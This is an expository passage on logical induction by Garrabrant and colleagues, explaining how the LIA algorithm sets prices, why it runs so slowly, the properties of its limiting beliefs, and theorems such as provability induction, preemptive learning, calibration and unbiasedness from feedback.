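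LIA is a logical inductor because no efficient trader exploits its prices. If one did, the firm would exploit them too. But the market maker keeps the firm's total gain below one dollar in every world, so the firm does not exploit them.

For example, suppose that at price p, trader 1 buys 10(0.6 − p) shares of φ, trader 2 buys 10(0.3 − p), and nobody else trades φ. The copies of trader 1 have a combined weight of 1/2 and those of trader 2 a combined weight of 1/4. On day 2, when both are in the firm, it orders 5(0.6 − p) + 2.5(0.3 − p) shares, which is zero at 50 cents. The tolerance allows other prices too, but suppose that the market maker finds this one. This price is the average of the prices at which the two traders switch from buying to selling, 60 and 30 cents, with twice as much weight on the first. In effect, trader 1 buys half a share from trader 2.

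If a proof of φ arrives on day 3, only worlds where φ is true remain open. The copy of trader 2 with a $1 budget sold two shares at 50 cents that are now worth a dollar each, so it has lost its whole budget and stops trading. The price that balances the remaining orders rises to about 54 cents, then climbs towards 60 cents as copies with larger budgets run out too. If these were the only traders, the price would stay near 60 cents until trader 1 tried to sell φ above that level and lost its money as well. But the full list also includes traders that buy φ at any price below a dollar. These traders can no longer lose money, and their orders push the price up to a dollar.

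Proofs thus affect the prices only through the budgets. The market maker protects against gains in all worlds, including those that the proofs have ruled out, and never uses the output of the deductive process. The algorithm also needs no information about what any sentence means. Garrabrant and colleagues point out that if someone numbered the basic sentences of arithmetic, LIA would receive only reports such as "92305 or 19666 is true" and "8517 is false", and would still develop accurate beliefs about arithmetic. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* concedes that the way LIA updates its beliefs is not very transparent, and leaves room for a more principled account of how a single inference should change a probability.

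### Running time

The market maker's search is extremely slow. With ten sentences and prices in whole cents, there are about $10^{20}$ possible lists of prices, and the market maker may have to check each against 1,024 combinations of truth values. The tolerance also halves every day, so the search needs finer and finer prices, and the firm's order grows with every trader that joins.

Garrabrant and colleagues call the running time "abysmal" but don't give a figure. It depends heavily on the order in which the program lists the traders and the rational numbers, and they leave that order unspecified because they chose their definitions for clarity, not speed. A better search could save a great deal of time, but no logical inductor over Peano arithmetic can run in polynomial time, as the previous section explained.

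Users also can't direct the algorithm toward a particular question. Someone who cares only about Goldbach's conjecture can't make it prioritize related sentences, because it runs the next program on its list whether or not that program has anything to do with the conjecture.

### Why there is no general deadline

Another drawback is the number of days the prices take to become accurate. Garrabrant and colleagues expect a trade-off between the time spent computing each day's prices and how fast the prices approach their limits, but they leave quantifying it to others. They prove that one kind of bound on this speed is impossible for any logical inductor over a theory that can describe computations.

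No program can compute, for every sentence φ and every margin ε, a deadline after which the price of φ stays above 1 − ε if φ is provable. Such a program would let us decide whether any given sentence is provable, which no program can do for the theories considered here. We would search for a proof of φ and, in parallel, for a margin ε and a day after the corresponding deadline on which the price is 1 − ε or less. If φ is provable, only the first search succeeds. If φ is not provable, its price in a logical inductor approaches a limit below 1, so only the second search succeeds.

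No computable formula in the length of φ and the margin ε gives, for every theorem φ, a day after which the inductor's probability for φ stays within ε of 1. Short theorems can have enormously long proofs, and a reasoner can't know in advance which ones do.

A weaker guarantee for LIA itself follows from the firm's accounts. The firm never gains more than one dollar, and its other copies never lose more than 2 dollars in total, so the copy of trader k with budget b can never be more than $3 \times 2^{k+b}$ dollars ahead. Consider a trader that waits until φ has been proved and then buys one share on every day that the price is 90 cents or less. It can't lose, so a budget of one dollar is enough. If it were the 20th trader on the list, it could make at most about 6.3 million dollars in total. It makes at least 10 cents on each day it buys, so after it starts trading, the price of φ could be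 90 cents or less on at most about 63 million days.

This bound limits the number of bad days but not when the last one occurs. The bound doubles with each place down the list, and a useful program may well be thousands of places down. The weights that let the firm include every efficient trader can therefore also leave most of them with little effect on the market for an extremely long time.

### Changing finitely many days

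A theorem on *closure under finite perturbations* shows how weak the criterion is on any given day. If two markets have the same prices on all but finitely many days, either both are logical inductors or neither is. Garrabrant and colleagues give the example of a logical inductor whose prices on day 23 are all changed to zero. It assigns probability 0 to 1+1=2 on that day, but it is still a logical inductor.

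The proof starts from a trader that exploits one of the markets and adapts it to exploit the other. Wherever the trader's formulas refer to a price from one of the changed days, the adapted trader uses the price from the first market instead. After the last changed day, the two traders place the same orders at the same prices. Their net worths can therefore differ only by a fixed amount that comes from earlier trades. If the first trader's losses are bounded and its gains are not, the same is true of the second.

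Day 23 is only an example. One could replace the first million days of prices with random numbers, or set them all to 100 percent, and still have a logical inductor. Any definition that concerns only long-run behaviour allows this, just as changing the first million terms of a sequence doesn't affect its limit. So if all you know about a price of 0.8 is that a logical inductor produced it on day 1,000, you have no reason to trust it. To rely on a particular day's belief, you need to know something about the program that produced it. Even that may not help much, as the bound of 63 million bad days for LIA shows.

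### Is an impractical algorithm worth having?

Garrabrant and colleagues accept all this. They call their account of logical uncertainty "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical" and don't intend logical inductors for practical use. They compare their algorithm with Ray Solomonoff's theory of prediction from the 1960s. Solomonoff's ideal predictor uses every computable hypothesis about its observations, gives more weight to simpler ones, and shifts weight towards those that predict well. No program can do this exactly, but practical *ensemble methods*, which combine the forecasts of many models and give more weight to the accurate ones, follow the same pattern and often work well. Garrabrant and colleagues hope that logical induction will lead to similar methods for logical uncertainty.

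The reply is fair about the theorem, because LIA shows that a computable reasoner can meet the criterion, and its speed doesn't matter for that purpose. The theorem doesn't settle whether practical methods will follow, and the success of ensemble methods is only an analogy.

A complete Python implementation of the definitions exists, but it is extremely inefficient. Proof assistants, programs that check every step of a mathematical argument, could help with the theory. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) uses the proof assistant Lean 4 in a neighbouring field, the study of programs that play games with access to one another's source code. The self-referential proofs in that field are laborious and error-prone by hand, and the Lean version relies only on Lean's three standard axioms. Such checking can catch mistakes in a proof that an algorithm works,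 but it doesn't make the algorithm faster.

In their 2016 paper, Garrabrant and colleagues suggest a more direct test of their hope but leave it to others to run. Researchers would choose a narrow domain, use a limited set of very fast traders, and replace the exhaustive search with a standard approximation method such as gradient descent, which improves a guess in small steps. They could then see whether the resulting prices come to follow logical patterns.

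## What a logical inductor believes in the limit

The logical induction criterion allows absurd prices on any finite number of days, but it constrains the limiting prices much more tightly. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the price of every sentence converges and that the limiting prices obey the laws of probability. In the limit, only sentences that the theory can neither prove nor refute have prices strictly between 0 and 1, and further theorems restrict those prices too.

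### Why prices settle

For every sentence φ, the limit

$$P_\infty(\phi) = \lim_{n\to\infty} P_n(\phi)$$

exists. Otherwise the price would cross some gap infinitely often, for instance between 40 and 60 cents, and the earlier trader that never holds more than one share could profit from every swing. Its orders may not jump at 40 and 60 cents, however, so Garrabrant and colleagues smooth them out. The trader could start buying when the price drops below 45 cents and complete its one share by 40, then start selling above 55 cents and have nothing left at 60. It pays at most 45 cents for any share and gets at least 55, so it earns at least 10 cents from each full swing and never has more than 45 cents at risk.

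The real gap may be much narrower, but for any two rational prices, some trader has those prices written into its program. None of these traders can exploit a logical inductor. The argument doesn't require a proof of φ, so the prices of independent sentences converge too.

### Why the limits are coherent

The price of a theorem converges to 1, because a trader could exploit any lower limit by buying a share every day, as in the example of "1+1=2". The price of a refutable sentence converges to 0 for the same reason, except that the trader would sell shares instead of buying them.

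Coherence also requires that $P_\infty(\phi \text{ or } \psi) = P_\infty(\phi) + P_\infty(\psi)$ whenever the theory proves that φ and ψ are not both true. Suppose instead that the price of φ settles at 30 cents, ψ at 40 and "φ or ψ" at 60. Each day a trader buys a share of "φ or ψ" for 60 cents and sells one share each of φ and ψ for 70 cents in total. Once the deductive process has ruled out the worlds where both are true, the trader makes 10 cents a day in every remaining world, because it collects a dollar and owes a dollar if one of the two sentences is true, and collects and owes nothing if neither is.

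This trader has to start after the proof has arrived and the prices have nearly settled. There may be no way to tell when that has happened, but a late enough day exists, and a program with that day hard-coded is an efficient trader.

By Gaifman's theorem, $P_\infty$ is a weighted mixture of complete consistent theories, each of which either affirms or denies every sentence. $P_\infty$ assigns probability 0 or 1 to any claim about the 87,653rd digit of pi. Demski's random theory also has a coherent limit, so coherence in the limit alone doesn't distinguish logical inductors.

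### Sentences that nobody can prove or refute

In statistics, *Cromwell's rule* forbids probabilities of 0 and 1 for anything except logical truths and falsehoods, because no evidence can move a probability away from 0 or 1 under Bayes' theorem. A logical inductor may break the rule on any particular day, but it can recover afterwards, and by the *non-dogmatism* theorem it obeys the rule in the limit. If the theory doesn't refute φ, then $P_\infty(\phi) > 0$, and if the theory doesn't prove φ, then $P_\infty(\phi) < 1$.

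The proof uses a buyer like the earlier one that profits when the price of an independent sentence falls towards zero. It could use one dollar to buy a share at 50 cents, another at 25 cents, another at 12.5 cents, and so on without end.

An infinite list of axioms can have probability zero as a whole even if each axiom has positive probability. The standard axioms of set theory, known as ZFC, form an infinite list, and if each independently had probability one half, the probability that all of them hold would be zero. Garrabrant and colleagues rule this out with a stronger theorem, *uniform non-dogmatism*. If a program can list sentences $\phi_1, \phi_2, \dots$ that are jointly consistent with the inductor's theory, then there is a single ε > 0 such that $P_\infty(\phi_n) \ge \varepsilon$ for every n. For an inductor over pure logic, where the symbol for set membership has no meaning yet,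 $\phi_n$ can be the conjunction of the first n axioms of ZFC. If ZFC is consistent, the inductor therefore gives positive limiting probability to all the axioms holding together.

The *Occam bounds* relate a sentence's distance from 0 and 1 to its complexity. The prefix complexity κ(φ) is roughly the length in bits of the shortest program that prints φ. A sentence that repeats one clause a million times is long, but its complexity is low. For each logical inductor there is a constant C > 0 such that

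$$P_\infty(\phi) \ge C\,2^{-\kappa(\phi)} \quad\text{if the theory does not refute } \phi,$$

$$P_\infty(\phi) \le 1 - C\,2^{-\kappa(\phi)} \quad\text{if the theory does not prove } \phi.$$

An idealized trader makes the lower bound plausible. It divides a dollar among all sentences, allotting $2^{-\kappa(\phi)}$ dollars to each sentence φ, which is possible because these amounts add up to at most one dollar. If φ were irrefutable and its price were a thousandth of its allotment, the trader could buy a thousand shares. If there were irrefutable sentences priced at arbitrarily small fractions of their allotments, the trader's plausible gains would be unbounded, though it could never lose more than its dollar.

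Twenty extra bits of complexity make the bound about a million times weaker. The theorem doesn't supply a value for C, so it gives no numerical bound for any particular sentence. It also doesn't determine where an independent sentence's limiting probability falls between the two bounds.

### Predicting sequences

A logical inductor can also predict data. We can add sentences $b_1, b_2, b_3, \dots$ that the theory does not constrain and treat them as unknown bits. The limiting price of "not $b_1$, and $b_2$, and $b_3$" is then the inductor's probability that the sequence begins 011.

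The standard of comparison is Solomonoff's ideal predictor, a *universal semimeasure* M. In one common version, a universal computer reads random coin flips as its program, and M(σ) is the probability that its output begins with the string σ. M is a semimeasure rather than a measure because some programs stop producing output after printing σ, so the probabilities of σ followed by 0 and σ followed by 1 may add up to less than M(σ). M gives every computable sequence a positive probability and predicts as well as any computable predictor, apart from a constant amount of error. No program can compute M, but a program can approximate it from below by running more and more programs and raising its estimate of M(σ) whenever it finds another whose output begins with σ.

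Garrabrant and colleagues prove that $P_\infty$ *dominates* M, meaning that for some constant C > 0,

$$P_\infty(\sigma) > C \cdot M(\sigma) \quad\text{for every finite string } \sigma.$$

A common score for a forecaster is the logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened. On this score, $P_\infty$ falls short of M by at most log(1/C) in total, however long the sequence.

Every initial stretch of the alternating sequence 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on has a probability above some fixed positive number. These probabilities cannot increase as the stretch gets longer, and since they also cannot shrink to zero, the ratio of each one to the one before must approach 1. This ratio is the probability of the next bit given all the earlier ones, so the probability that the next bit continues the pattern approaches 1.

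The domination is *strict*, because no constant makes M dominate $P_\infty$. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* gives the example of sequences that encode completions of Peano arithmetic, in which the nth bit is the truth value of the nth arithmetical sentence. A program can list the conditions that such a sequence must meet, so by uniform non-dogmatism $P_\infty$ gives the set of these sequences positive probability. M gives the set probability zero, because otherwise a computer fed with coin flips would have a positive chance of printing a complete and consistent extension of Peano arithmetic, which is impossible. $P_\infty$ can assign positive probability where M cannot because market prices can fall as well as rise, whereas estimates of M can only rise.

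This also explains why one can't get good beliefs about arithmetic just by conditioning M on one more axiom of Peano arithmetic each day. M's probability for the conjunction of the axioms tends to zero, and conditional probabilities may be badly behaved when their denominator approaches zero.

### Adding an axiom

The conditional probability of φ given ψ on day n is the usual ratio,

$$P_n(\phi \mid \psi) = \frac{P_n(\phi \text{ and } \psi)}{P_n(\psi)},$$

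except that Garrabrant and colleagues cap it at 1. They need the cap because early prices can be incoherent. If on day 17 the market charges 12 cents for "φ and ψ" but only 1 cent for ψ, the ratio is 1,200 percent. They also set the conditional probability to 1 when the price of ψ is zero.

Even so, the conditional prices form a logical inductor over the original theory with ψ added as an axiom. Suppose that ψ costs 50 cents and "φ and ψ" costs 20 cents, so the conditional price of φ is 40 cents. A trader can bet on φ at this price by buying one share of "φ and ψ" and selling 0.4 shares of ψ, at no net cost. If ψ is false, the trader breaks even. If ψ is true, it gains 60 cents if φ is true and loses 40 cents if φ is false, exactly as if it had bought φ for 40 cents. We could therefore turn a trader that exploited the conditional prices into one that exploits the original market. If ψ is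 consistent with the theory, non-dogmatism also ensures that the denominator, the price of ψ, doesn't tend to zero.

The theorem extends to a growing list of axioms. One can start with a logical inductor over pure logic, condition it on the first n axioms of Peano arithmetic on day n, and obtain a logical inductor over Peano arithmetic.

### Conditioning on something false

The theorem about conditioning holds trivially when ψ is refutable. Adding ψ makes the theory inconsistent, and once the deductive process has exposed the contradiction, no open worlds remain in which a trader could have made money, so any market meets the criterion. Mathematicians can say sensible things about what would follow if Fermat's last theorem were false, but the conditioning theorem doesn't guarantee that a logical inductor conditioned on its negation will do the same.

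The forum post *Counterfactual Induction* identifies a problem that can arise long before a sentence is refuted. A logical inductor can learn that sentences of a certain kind are false and give them very low prices, and traders then need little money to distort probabilities conditional on those sentences. For example, if ψ costs 0.01 cents and "φ and ψ" costs 0.002 cents, the conditional probability of φ given ψ is 20 percent. A rise of only 0.006 cents in the price of "φ and ψ" makes it 80 percent, and a trader with a dollar to lose can order more than 10,000 shares at these prices. The concern is consistent with the 2016 paper, in which Garrabrant and colleagues call reasoning about contradictory states of affairs "interesting but unclear".

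*Counterfactual Induction* proposes to judge claims in an impossible world by the length of their shortest disproofs. The resulting values need not be probabilities. In the post's example, exactly one of four events must happen, and each claim that "one of these three events happens" has a value of about one half. If prices were probabilities, the four such claims would cost three dollars in total but be worth only about two, so a trader could profit by selling them. The proposal is unfinished because its author could not show that the five properties it requires are compatible.

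### Confirming every instance

The Collatz conjecture says that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd, you will eventually reach 1. Computers have confirmed this for a vast range of starting numbers, and many people take that as evidence that the conjecture is true. *How much is known about the “inference rules” of logical induction?*, another forum post, asks whether logical inductors obey two rules that would support this kind of reasoning. Let U be the statement that every number has some property. The first rule is that learning a single instance of U should never make U less likely. The second is that the probability of U should approach 1 as the inductor learns more and more instances.

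In the limit, conditioning on a single instance of U can't lower the probability of U. Because U implies each of its instances, its limiting probability given an instance is $P_\infty(U)$ divided by the limiting probability of that instance, and this quotient is at least $P_\infty(U)$. The logical induction criterion doesn't guarantee this on any particular day.

Confirming the instances of a general statement doesn't always bring a logical inductor toward certainty about it. Every true instance of the Collatz conjecture can be proved by writing out the steps that lead to 1. Each one therefore has a limiting price of 1, and conditioning on it makes no difference. If Peano arithmetic can't prove the conjecture, non-dogmatism keeps the conjecture's limiting price below 1 even if all its instances are true.

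The rule also fails for properties whose instances are themselves independent of the theory. Let $A_N$ be the conjunction of the instances from 0 to N. By the definition of conditional probability,

$$P_\infty(U \mid A_N) = \frac{P_\infty(U)}{P_\infty(U) + P_\infty(A_N \text{ and not } U)}.$$

If the theory can't prove U even with all the instances as extra axioms, then the sentences "$A_N$ and not U" are jointly consistent with it. By uniform non-dogmatism, their probabilities all stay above some ε > 0. For example, if U has probability 0.2 and ε is 0.05, no number of confirmed instances can raise the probability of U above 0.8. The probability of the next instance still approaches 1, as it did for the alternating bits, because the probability of $A_N$ never falls below that of U.

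The inductor believes every instance of U but still doubts U itself because of *non-standard numbers*. Some structures satisfy all the axioms of Peano arithmetic but contain extra elements larger than every ordinary number 0, 1, 2 and so on. U can be false in such a structure because one of these extra elements lacks the property. No formula of arithmetic can exclude them by picking out exactly the ordinary numbers. Such a formula would be true of 0, and of n + 1 whenever it was true of n, so by mathematical induction it would be true of every element, including the extra ones. The deductive process therefore never produces evidence against them.

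Sawin and Demski's theorem shows that a computable reasoner can avoid this doubt only by giving up something else. A sentence's limiting price doesn't determine how much a particular discovery should change a reasoner's confidence in it today. Garrabrant and colleagues begin their paper by asking how much one's confidence in the twin prime conjecture should rise after Yitang Zhang's proof, published in 2014, that infinitely many pairs of primes lie within a fixed distance of each other.

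## What a logical inductor learns before proofs arrive

The theorems in *Logical Induction* about prices before a proof arrives concern infinite lists of related sentences. If a polynomial-time program can write out such a list, one sentence a day, a logical inductor's prices come to follow many of the patterns in it, often long before the deductive process reaches the later sentences. *Logical Induction* gives no figure for how much Zhang's proof should have raised anyone's confidence in the twin prime conjecture.

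### Lists of theorems

Suppose that $\phi_1, \phi_2, \dots$ is an efficiently computable list of sentences, and that every one of them is a theorem. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that in this case

$$\lim_{n\to\infty} P_n(\phi_n) = 1.$$

This result is called *provability induction*. If the theory refutes every sentence on the list, the limit is 0 instead. The length of the proofs makes no difference. Even if the deductive process doesn't reach the proof of $\phi_n$ until day $2^n$ or far later, the price of $\phi_n$ on day $n$ still approaches 1 as $n$ grows.

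"Logical Induction" gives the example of a program, prg, that takes a number n, runs for an extremely long time and always outputs 0, 1 or 2. Peano arithmetic can't prove that it always does so. For any particular n, however, it can prove the sentence "prg(n) is 0, 1 or 2", because the program halts. Writing this sentence down takes almost no time, however long the program runs. The list of these sentences is therefore efficiently computable, and since each one is provable, the price of the nth sentence on day n tends to a dollar. The general statement that prg outputs 0, 1 or 2 on every input isn't provable, so by non-dogmatism its limiting price is below a dollar.

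If the day's theorem cost less than 90 cents infinitely often, the patient trader described earlier, which waits for each proof before buying again, would exploit the market. The trader must rerun the deductive process in polynomial time, so it may find a proof long after the process produced it, but this only delays the next purchase.

Garrabrant and colleagues compare the program that writes the list to Srinivasa Ramanujan, who produced many mathematical claims without proofs, and the market's prices to the beliefs of G. H. Hardy, who tried to verify them. After Hardy has verified enough of the claims, he begins to trust the later ones, including those he is far from being able to prove. The theorem applies only if every claim on the list is true. The results about frequencies below cover a source that is right 95 percent of the time.

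In the spreadsheet of sentences and days, provability induction concerns the diagonal, which holds the price of the nth sentence on day n. The choice of this diagonal is fairly arbitrary. If a program can list the theorems one a day, another program can list only those in positions 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on. Applied to this second list, the theorem shows that the price of the $n^2$th sentence of the original list is already close to a dollar on day n, once n is large enough. A companion theorem, *persistence of knowledge*, covers the days after the diagonal. If the limiting prices of the sentences follow an efficiently computable pattern $p_1, p_2, \dots$, then the price of $\phi_n$ stays close to $p_n$ from day n onwards, with an error that vanishes as n grows.

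None of this helps someone who wants to know about one conjecture. Goldbach's conjecture could be the 40th sentence on a list of theorems, but a limit doesn't constrain the 40th price. The theorem also doesn't give a date by which the diagonal prices come close to a dollar.

### Relations between undecided sentences

The claims "prg(n) is 0", "prg(n) is 1" and "prg(n) is 2" are each provable for some n and refutable for others, so provability induction doesn't determine their prices. But exactly one of them is true for each n, and Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the sum of their prices on day n approaches $1 as n grows. If the sum were $1.10 infinitely often, a trader could make ten cents each time by selling one share of each claim and paying out exactly $1 once the deductive process had proved the value of prg(n). The theorem holds for any fixed number of lists of sentences, provided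 that the theory proves for each n that exactly one of the nth sentences is true.

A more general theorem, *affine coherence*, covers every linear inequality between truth values. Let $A_n$ be a portfolio such as "one share each of $\phi_n$ and $\psi_n$, minus 50 cents in cash". A program must be able to write out the portfolios in polynomial time, and their total size must stay below some fixed bound. Let W range over the worlds consistent with the whole theory. Then

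$$\liminf_{n\to\infty}\, \inf_W W(A_n) \;\le\; \liminf_{n\to\infty} P_\infty(A_n) \;\le\; \liminf_{n\to\infty} P_n(A_n).$$

If the portfolio is worth at least b dollars in every such world, its price on day n is at least b dollars minus an amount that goes to zero as n grows. A matching theorem gives upper bounds. For instance, suppose prg(n) is 0 whenever a second program, helper(n), reports an error. Then the price of "prg(n) is 0" on day n is at least the price of "helper(n) reports an error", again minus an amount that goes to zero.

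Prices can satisfy such constraints and still be wrong. Garrabrant and colleagues imagine seven lists of sentences where, for each n, exactly three of the seven nth sentences are true, but it is hard to tell which. The seven prices eventually add up to about $3. As the deductive process refutes one sentence and other constraints raise the price of another, the remaining prices shift and the total stays the same. Affine coherence alone would also permit prices of $1 for three false sentences and $0 for the other four.

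*Inductive Coherence*, an earlier proposal by Garrabrant and colleagues, already required the probabilities of three such sentences to add up to nearly 1. It also required the probability of a contradiction to tend to 0, and the probability of the nth sentence on day n to converge if each sentence on an efficiently computable list implies the next. These conditions imply that if $\phi_n$ and $\psi_n$ are provably equivalent, they have nearly the same probability. Exactly one of $\phi_n$, "not $\phi_n$" and a contradiction is true, and so is exactly one of $\psi_n$, "not $\phi_n$" and a contradiction. Both sets of probabilities therefore add up to nearly 1, and subtracting one sum from the other gives the result. The conditions also imply that on an endless list of mutually exclusive sentences, the probability of the nth sentence on day n tends to 0.

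To meet these conditions, the proposal modifies Demski's random theory. It draws random programs instead of random sentences. Each program may print a list of sentences, which the process accepts or discards together, so a short program can add an entire pattern at once. Logical inductors satisfy all the conditions of inductive coherence, and the later paper calls logical induction a much stronger notion. Unlike inductive coherence, logical induction also covers frequencies.

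Mathematicians also rely on looser connections. In the comments on Yuan's (2016) blog post presenting the theory, *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction*, David Corfield, who has written on the philosophy of mathematics, objected that much of a mathematician's confidence comes from analogy. He cited George Pólya's rule that if A is analogous to B and A is found to be true, B becomes more likely. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, one of the inventors of logical induction, replied that a logical inductor learns some analogies. If a program can write out pairs of hard sentences that are usually both true or both false, the prices within each pair move closer together, except where the inductor can do better by separating them. Mike Shulman doubted that many real analogies come as two lists matched one for one. His doubt seems justified for an analogy between two whole theories, which mathematicians may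 sense before they can write down any pair of corresponding statements.

### Reaching a price early

Provability induction applies only if a fast program can write out the true sentences. Garrabrant and colleagues use the fast-growing Ackermann function to construct sentences for which this seems impossible. In its usual form, Ack(1,1) is 3, Ack(2,2) is 7, Ack(3,3) is 61, and Ack(4,4) is far too large to write out in decimal. Let $\phi_n$ be the claim that the Ack(n,n)-th decimal digit of pi is a 7. Each claim is easy to write down, and the theory proves or refutes it, but apparently no fast program can tell which.

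Suppose that the price of every such claim eventually spends a long time at 10 cents before the digit is known. Could the inductor take until long after day n to bring $\phi_n$ to that price? The *preemptive learning* theorem excludes this. For any efficiently computable list,

$$\liminf_{n\to\infty} P_n(\phi_n) = \liminf_{n\to\infty}\, \sup_{m\ge n} P_m(\phi_n).$$

The expression after the second limit is the highest price that $\phi_n$ reaches on day n or later. If that price is at least 10 cents for every large n, the price on day n can't keep falling below 10 cents by any fixed margin. A matching theorem shows that if the lowest price from day n onward is at most 10 cents for every large n, the day-n price can't keep rising above 10 cents by any fixed margin. When both conditions hold, the day-n price tends to 10 cents.

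If sentences regularly cost 50 cents on their own day and rose to 70 cents later, a trader could make a profit by buying early and selling late, without needing a single proof. This is why the preemptive learning theorem holds, but the theorem doesn't determine the later price. If the inductor were going to hold these sentences at 40 cents, the theorem would only require it to do so by day n.

### Frequencies and the Benford test

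Savage's rule was to judge a claim by how often similar claims are true. The *Benford test*, which Garrabrant and colleagues proposed before the logical induction criterion, is an early formal target of this kind. Under Benford's law, the first digit of many naturally occurring numbers is d with frequency $\log_{10}(1 + 1/d)$, so 1 is the most common first digit, at about 30.1 percent. The powers of 3 provably follow the law.

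The test uses a sequence of enormous powers of 3, written $3\uparrow^n 3$, in which each additional arrow repeats the previous operation. With one arrow the value is $3^3 = 27$, and with two it is $3^{27}$, or about 7.6 trillion. With three arrows it is a tower of exponents containing about 7.6 trillion 3s, and probably no one will ever know its first digit. A program passes the test if its probability for "the first digit of $3\uparrow^n 3$ is a 1" tends to $\log_{10} 2 \approx 0.30103$ as n grows, and it computes these probabilities within a set time limit.

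A program could pass by having 0.30103 written into it. The *generalized* Benford test therefore requires the right probability on every *irreducible pattern*, a list of sentences in which no suitably fast program can pick out a selection with a different frequency of truth. More exactly, there must be a constant c such that for every selecting program W and every m of at least 3, the frequency among the first m sentences it selects differs from p by less than

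$$\frac{c\,k(W)\sqrt{\log\log m}}{\sqrt{m}},$$

where k(W) is the length of W in bits. The square roots come from the law of the iterated logarithm, a theorem about how far the frequencies of independent coin flips stray from their average. Longer programs get more leeway because there are more of them, and some will find a lucky selection by chance.

Garrabrant and colleagues also give an algorithm that passes the generalized test by searching for a suitable comparison class. For each candidate probability P, it considers short programs Y that accept the sentence, and looks for a short program X that accepts it too. Among the sentences that both programs accept and that the algorithm has had time to decide, the frequency of truth should be close to P. The algorithm chooses the P that gives the best result under its worst-case Y. Passing the generalized test implies passing the ordinary Benford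 test only on the assumption that the first digits of $3\uparrow^n 3$ form an irreducible pattern. The paper leaves open whether a program could pass the generalized test and also have probabilities that converge to coherent limits. Logical inductors both learn frequencies and have coherent limits, in a setting where the probability of each sentence may change from day to day.

### What pseudorandom means

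The definition of a logical inductor uses weightings in place of programs that select sentences. A weighting $w_1, w_2, \dots$ gives each sentence a weight between 0 and 1, and the weights must sum to infinity. A polynomial-time program must write out the formula for each $w_n$, which may depend continuously on market prices up to day $n$. One weighting might select the sentences in even positions. Another might select the $n$th sentence if its price on day $n$ is above 50 cents, with the weight changing gradually around that price.

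Let $t_i$ be 1 if the theory proves $\phi_i$ and 0 if it refutes it. A list of sentences that the theory can settle is *pseudorandom with frequency p* if, for every such weighting,

$$\lim_{n\to\infty} \frac{\sum_{i\le n} w_i\, t_i}{\sum_{i\le n} w_i} = p.$$

If an efficiently computable list meets this condition, then $P_n(\phi_n)$ tends to p.

To see why, suppose p is 0.1 and the price drops below 8 cents infinitely often. A trader that buys on those days is using one of the permitted weightings, so about a tenth of its shares end up worth a dollar. Each share costs less than 8 cents and is worth 10 cents on average. The trader can lose only a finite amount from an unlucky start, and it can bound its possible losses by limiting how many unsettled shares it holds. If the price exceeded 12 cents infinitely often, a trader could profit by selling.

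The price of a claim about a digit of pi depends on the digit's position. A program can compute the nth digit in time polynomial in n, so on day n it can write out whichever is true of "the nth digit is a 7" and "the nth digit is not a 7". By provability induction, the price of the true claim tends to a dollar, not to 10 or 90 cents. The 10-cent price appears only for digits too far out for any trader to compute in time, such as the Ack(n,n)th digits, and each of these prices still goes to zero or a dollar once the deductive process proves whether the digit is a 7.

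Even then, the result assumes that the digits in these places are pseudorandom, which nobody has proved. As Yuan points out, whether pi is *normal* in base 10 is a wide open problem. Normality would require every digit to appear equally often, and likewise every block of digits of a given length. A proof of normality would not be enough, because it concerns the digits as a whole, and the places Ack(n,n) make up a vanishing fraction of them. The theorem implies nothing about the 87,653rd digit taken alone.

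### Calibration and late feedback

A forecaster is *calibrated* if about 80 percent of the claims to which it gives probability 80 percent are true, and likewise for other probabilities. Garrabrant and colleagues prove a version of this for logical inductors. Their result covers any efficiently computable list of sentences that the theory can settle. If infinitely many sentences on the list have a price close to 80 cents on their own day, and the fraction of those that are true converges, it converges to about 80 percent.

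Calibration alone is a weak virtue. A forecaster whose 80 percent claims come true only 60 percent of the time can fix its record by giving 80 percent to some claims it knows to be true. A second theorem makes this kind of cheating harder. For any weighting of the kind used to define pseudorandomness, consider the average bias

$$\frac{\sum_{i\le n} w_i\,\bigl(P_i(\phi_i) - t_i\bigr)}{\sum_{i\le n} w_i}.$$

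The theorem guarantees only that this average comes arbitrarily close to 0 infinitely often. The average need not converge, but if it does, it converges to 0. A weighting could select only known truths that the forecaster had underpriced, which would make the bias in their prices obvious.

Garrabrant and colleagues construct a list of sentences for which the running fraction of true sentences presumably doesn't converge. The first sentence states that the digit of pi in place Ack(1,1) is even, the next 10 all state that the digit in place Ack(2,2) is even, the next 100 do the same for Ack(3,3), and so on. Someone who can't predict these digits should give each late sentence a probability of one half. But if the fourth digit is even, the 1,000 sentences about it make at least 90 percent of the first 1,111 sentences true. If the fifth is odd, at most 10 percent of the first 11,111 are true.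 As long as even and odd digits keep alternating, the fraction keeps swinging, and a forecaster with the right probabilities looks badly biased most of the time.

Garrabrant, Soares and Taylor (2016), in *Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays*, examine the same difficulty with coins. Forecasters predict the first coin flip once, the second 10 times, the third 100 times and so on, with ten times as many predictions for each new flip. They learn each result only after making all their predictions about it. The penalty for a prediction is the square of its error. A sensible forecaster always gives heads a 50 percent chance and loses a quarter of a point each time. A gambler always gives heads a 100 percent chance. If the first three flips are tails, the gambler has lost 111 points and the sensible forecaster 27.75. If the fourth is heads, the gambler's total stays at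 111 and the sensible forecaster's rises to 277.75. If a second gambler always predicts tails, no forecaster can keep its average disadvantage against both gamblers close to zero.

The remedy is to score only predictions made after the result of the previous scored prediction is known. Each coin then counts at most once, so the gamblers can't win a thousand points with one lucky guess. The 2016 paper gives an algorithm that uses such scores. If one of the forecasters it draws on gives the best possible predictions on some part of the sequence, the algorithm's predictions there approach that forecaster's. The bounds on how long this takes are very weak.

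The theorem on *unbiasedness from feedback* applies this remedy to logical inductors. The weighting may count only days that are far enough apart for a program to determine whether each counted sentence is true before the next counted day. If settling $\phi_n$ takes $2^n$ steps, for example, one could count day 5, then day 32, then day $2^{32}$ (about 4.3 billion). The average bias converges to 0 on any such weighting, whether or not the frequency of truth converges. Timely feedback lets a trader stake a limited amount, wait for the result, and then bet again. Without it, the trader would have to keep betting on a cluster before its earlier bets there were settled, and its possible losses would be unbounded.

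This theorem is about averages, so a price on a counted day may still be far from the truth. It also doesn't cover the days the weighting skips, which are nearly all the days in this example.

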